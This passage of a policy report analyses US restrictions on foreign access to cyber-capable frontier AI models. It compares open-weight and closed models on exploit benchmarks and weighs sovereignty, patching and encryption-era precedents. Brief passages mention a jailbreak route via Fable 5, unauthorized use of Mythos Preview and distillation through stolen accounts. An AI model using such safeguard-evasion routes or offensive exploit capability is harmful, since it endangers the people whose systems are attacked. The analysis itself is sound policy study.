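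The bank can remove the American provider altogether only by running an open-weight model on its own computers. That does not guarantee the model is trustworthy, since CrowdStrike found the Tibet effect in a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that it ran itself. The bank would also have to secure the computers, and a badly run server in Toronto may be easier for a criminal to break into than Anthropic's servers.

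### How governments have responded

Many governments had begun to invest in their own AI before June, and the shutdown gave them another reason to do so. RUSI lists a European package that includes support for home-grown AI tools and a proposed law to expand cloud capacity. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Latin America has Latam-GPT, and Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. American companies have tried to reassure their customers, and Microsoft has promised European governments that it would go to court over any order to suspend its services there.

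Money alone has not made countries independent in AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still gets its chips from the United States under American export conditions. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, while a single American site, Colossus 2, has about 550,000. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually American. Such projects often replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips or cloud software.

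Woodward and Rogoyski therefore propose a layered strategy. A state would run capable models on computers it controls, train specialists and fix basic security weaknesses, in addition to using access guarantees, open-weight models and shared regional computing. They estimate that computers for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than ten million. Training one frontier model may cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and the cost keeps rising.

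The plan's main attraction is that its layers protect against different failures. A guarantee from Washington could provide the best model in ordinary times but might not survive a crisis, when an open-weight model would still work. However, open-weight models could become harder to obtain. In July 2026 there were reports that the US might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop publishing new ones. Under the plan, states would therefore hold their own copies instead of counting on a download site.

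Woodward and Rogoyski compare foreign access to frontier AI models with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately blurred the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. European countries built Galileo even though most of them were American allies, Russia revived its own system, and China built another. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise from the state that controls a system is never fully credible, even to its allies.

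The GPS comparison explains why Europe might want to build an alternative better than it shows that one would work. A navigation satellite stays useful for years, but a frontier model can fall behind in months, so a European rival to Mythos would need billions in new funding for each generation. Dependence on AI also exposes users more than dependence on GPS does. A GPS receiver only picks up a signal, so the United States learns nothing about a ship that uses it, whereas the Toronto bank has to send its code to get an answer.

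### The case for accepting dependence

Many foreign institutions could reasonably decide to accept these risks. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong commercial reason to keep foreign customers connected and protect their data. This revenue gave Anthropic a reason to get the June order lifted, though it did not prevent the order.

Being cut off is also less damaging if the user has a decent substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country without a frontier model can therefore soon obtain last year's frontier abilities, which are enough for much routine defence. They warn that this is a minimum, because attackers may have better models.

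The extra exposure may also be small. A typical foreign bank already keeps email, customer records and source code with American cloud companies subject to the same laws. Refusing Mythos would keep one more kind of data out of reach of those laws, but it would leave more flaws in the bank's software that criminals could find. For a bank in an allied country, ransomware is probably a more urgent danger than NSA surveillance.

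The balance is different for a ministry that negotiates with Washington, or a state-owned company that trades with a country under US sanctions. American intelligence agencies have an obvious interest in both, and neither can count on commercial pressure to protect it. Such an institution could use a hosted model for public and widely used software, and an open-weight model that it runs itself for its own code and network plans. The Toronto bank could also run an open-weight model for its most sensitive payment systems, but the search would be less thorough where a missed flaw would do the most damage.

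## Do limits on foreign access achieve their aim?

A government that limits foreign access to a frontier model may want to keep the tool from attackers, give defenders time to patch, slow rival AI developers, or gain leverage over allies. American officials raised the first two aims in June, when they spoke of foreign military intelligence and of needing a few weeks to strengthen the government's own security. Slowing rivals is the usual argument for controls on chips. No American official has publicly called leverage a reason for the order, though critics suspect it was one.

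The aims can conflict. Keeping Mythos from the Toronto bank may make the model slightly harder for a spy to reach, but it gives the bank less time to patch. How well the limits serve each of the four aims depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of models that anyone can download.

### How far ahead are the closed models?

In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, shortly before the company was due to release its weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

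One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 possible steps, from crashing the program to taking it over, and the model's score is the share of them it achieves across all the flaws.

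Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. Leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

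The testers also used the undefended 32-step company network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one run in ten. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two strongest completed six and seven runs in ten.

Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, so their scores don't measure what an ordinary customer could get. Fable 5 passed risky security requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 38% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier test, even without those safeguards. The American lead was therefore much smaller than 76 to 32 for an attacker with an ordinary account.

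Testers estimate how many months open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI combines many cyber tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, is 6 to 7 months behind.

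In December, AISI reported that Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had caught up with Mythos as it was in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi took over a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to show which is better. Neither model broke into the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so.

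| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

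In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, a model five months behind the frontier could handle tasks about half as long.

In a November report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the US can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from Zhipu, the maker of GLM. In September, an American developer judged that this model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. This fits the other estimates, so the lead seems to have shortened rather than disappeared. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicts that open-weight models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

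### Keeping the tool from attackers

Restricting the strongest models probably keeps some abilities from attackers for a few months. In July, an attacker who had only open-weight models would have struggled to turn a known Chrome flaw into full control of a computer. By September, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. But by November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks and cost about $42 per successful attack.

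Many attackers don't need the best model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models are weaker than the best open-weight models but very cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

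Restricting one company's model also leaves its rivals' models available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, but that Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 41%. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits, so withholding it denied attackers some capability.

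The order's ban on Fable 5 denied foreigners much less, because they could still use Opus 4.8, which already answered most of Fable's risky security questions. The ban mainly took away whatever the jailbreak added.

A provider can easily switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did when it cut off every user within five hours. The R Street Institute therefore goes too far in arguing that export controls can only work where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit. But it is much harder to keep a model available to a French hospital while blocking a spy who claims to work there.

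### Time to fix flaws first

The strongest argument for limits is that defenders can use the lead to repair their systems. A provider gives a new model to defenders, who use it to find and fix flaws. Five months later, attackers get a model just as good, but the flaws it would have found have already been patched.

In the earlier invented example, the Toronto bank fixed 25 of the serious flaws it found with Mythos each week. At that rate, it would fix 525 in five months, or about 21 weeks. If the bank were denied access because it is Canadian, it would fix none of these with the model's help, and it would start looking for flaws on the same day as its attackers. The argument for giving defenders a model before the public therefore also supports including foreign defenders.

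A supporter of tighter limits could answer that every new user is another possible leak. If each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak over five months is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. Admitting more banks therefore carries a real risk. But the provider can close a stolen account, so such a leak usually gives an attacker days or weeks with the model, while an excluded bank goes without it for all five months.

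The plan needs a real lead, quick patching and few leaks. The lead is real, but patching may be too slow. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

A patch can also help attackers. ExploitBench gives the model a flawed program and its patch, and an attacker has both when a software maker has published a fix that a bank hasn't installed. As open-weight models get better at this test, banks have less time to install each patch.

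Leaks have already happened. Unauthorized people used Mythos Preview from its first day, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable.

### Slowing rival developers

A rival company could use a hosted model to write code and run experiments, or train its own model on the hosted model's answers (distillation). Anthropic had already refused customers in China and companies controlled from there, so extending the ban to Canadians and Germans did little more to slow Moonshot or Alibaba. The big distillation campaigns of the summer went through resellers and stolen accounts.

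Chips probably matter more, but the evidence on chip controls is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that three years of restrictions pushed Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods and narrowed the gap. The gap is small. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on general ability since January. But there might have been no gap at all without the controls, so its size doesn't show that they failed. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that the June ban was a great move for China, but also that export controls are why Chinese companies are not at the cutting edge.

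Some supporters of tough controls on China opposed the June order. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, wants a big lead over China because it gives the government time to write careful rules. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), he called it "insane" that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes let the chips used to build them reach China. His position is consistent, because a Canadian bank is a customer, while a Chinese developer with enough chips can build a competing model.

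McGuire guessed in June that open models would catch up with Mythos in about eight months. On AISI's networks, they did so in about five. Supporters of chip controls can see this as a reason to tighten them, while opponents can see it as proof that they don't work.

The White House framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the administration has considered other measures against Chinese ones, including an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such an order would bind only American companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that leaving open models out of the framework could help Chinese developers.

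### Leverage over allies

CEPA describes access as a foreign policy tool that the US can use on its own, with immediate effect everywhere. After the June order, G7 leaders spent part of a summit asking for exemptions, but no ally is publicly known to have given anything in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions, but as part of a larger partnership that also gave it chips.

Cutting off access also gives allies a reason to depend less on American suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, France cited the loss of access when it announced that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Palantir doesn't develop frontier models and had no part in the dispute, but it lost business over it. A threat to cut off access is most useful against a country with no substitute, and the substitutes are now about five months behind the frontier.

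### Lost defence, lost sales and switching

Defenders lost a tool they were using. Moussouris, the security specialist who read Amazon's findings, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", CEPA reports.

Nobody has published a count of the flaws that stayed open because of the order. Organisations that had used Mythos Preview since April probably had a long list of flaws to work through in the meantime. Foreign partners admitted on 2 June had only ten days to build such a list, and were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable returned.

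Immediate business losses were probably small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that few companies had built anything important on models that were three days old. A suspension after a year of use would do far more damage. Forrester advises customers to have more than one supplier but warns against simply moving to a non-American one, which would bring its own export risks. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

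It is harder to show that customers have switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to several launches right after the order, which they say were no coincidence. Zhipu promoted GLM-5.2 as a model without borders, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. The advertising was probably a response to the order, but developers must have started work on these models before 12 June. The launches show that sellers saw an opportunity, but they are little evidence that customers switched.

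The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before the order. Fortune reported that Chinese companies already had the four most-used models in the week of 8 June, and the order came on the Friday evening of that week.

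Price explains much of the rise. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Isolating the effect of the June order would require comparing foreign and American customers' choices before and after it, and no such comparison is publicly known. Even that comparison might miss the order's effect on banks and ministries, which can take a year to change suppliers.

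Most claims about lost customers are therefore still predictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the damage to trust to be hard to repair. They may be right, but it will take years to check. CEPA's prediction that Chinese models would probably match Fable 5 within months has held up better, at least on AISI's simulated networks.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US has tried before to keep a security technology from foreigners. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only software with weak keys. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and an export version with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a 40-bit key by trying possible keys on about 120 ordinary workstations and a few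 larger machines.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite American export controls. People in other countries copied American programs or wrote their own, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Supporters could fairly say the controls had delayed the widespread use of strong encryption for several years and so helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages.

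In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. This put Americans at risk too. Americans could be exposed in a similar way if foreign software makers have to use a weaker AI model to find flaws in their products, because American hospitals and banks also run those products.

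The comparison with encryption fails in other ways. Encryption mainly protects its user, while Mythos can also be used to attack other people's systems, which is a better reason to restrict it. A skilled programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips. Most importantly, a provider can switch off a hosted model, while nobody could recall encryption code once it was public. Nobody can recall the published weights of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro either, so the encryption precedent fits open-weight models much better.

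Because a provider can turn a hosted model on and off, a government can also end a limit when it stops being useful. Once an open-weight model is equally good at attacking, keeping the hosted model from a Canadian bank denies attackers very little but still deprives the bank of its best tool. On AISI's tests, the open-weight model Kimi matched Mythos 5 at attacking in November, though Kimi may still be weaker at things those tests don't measure.
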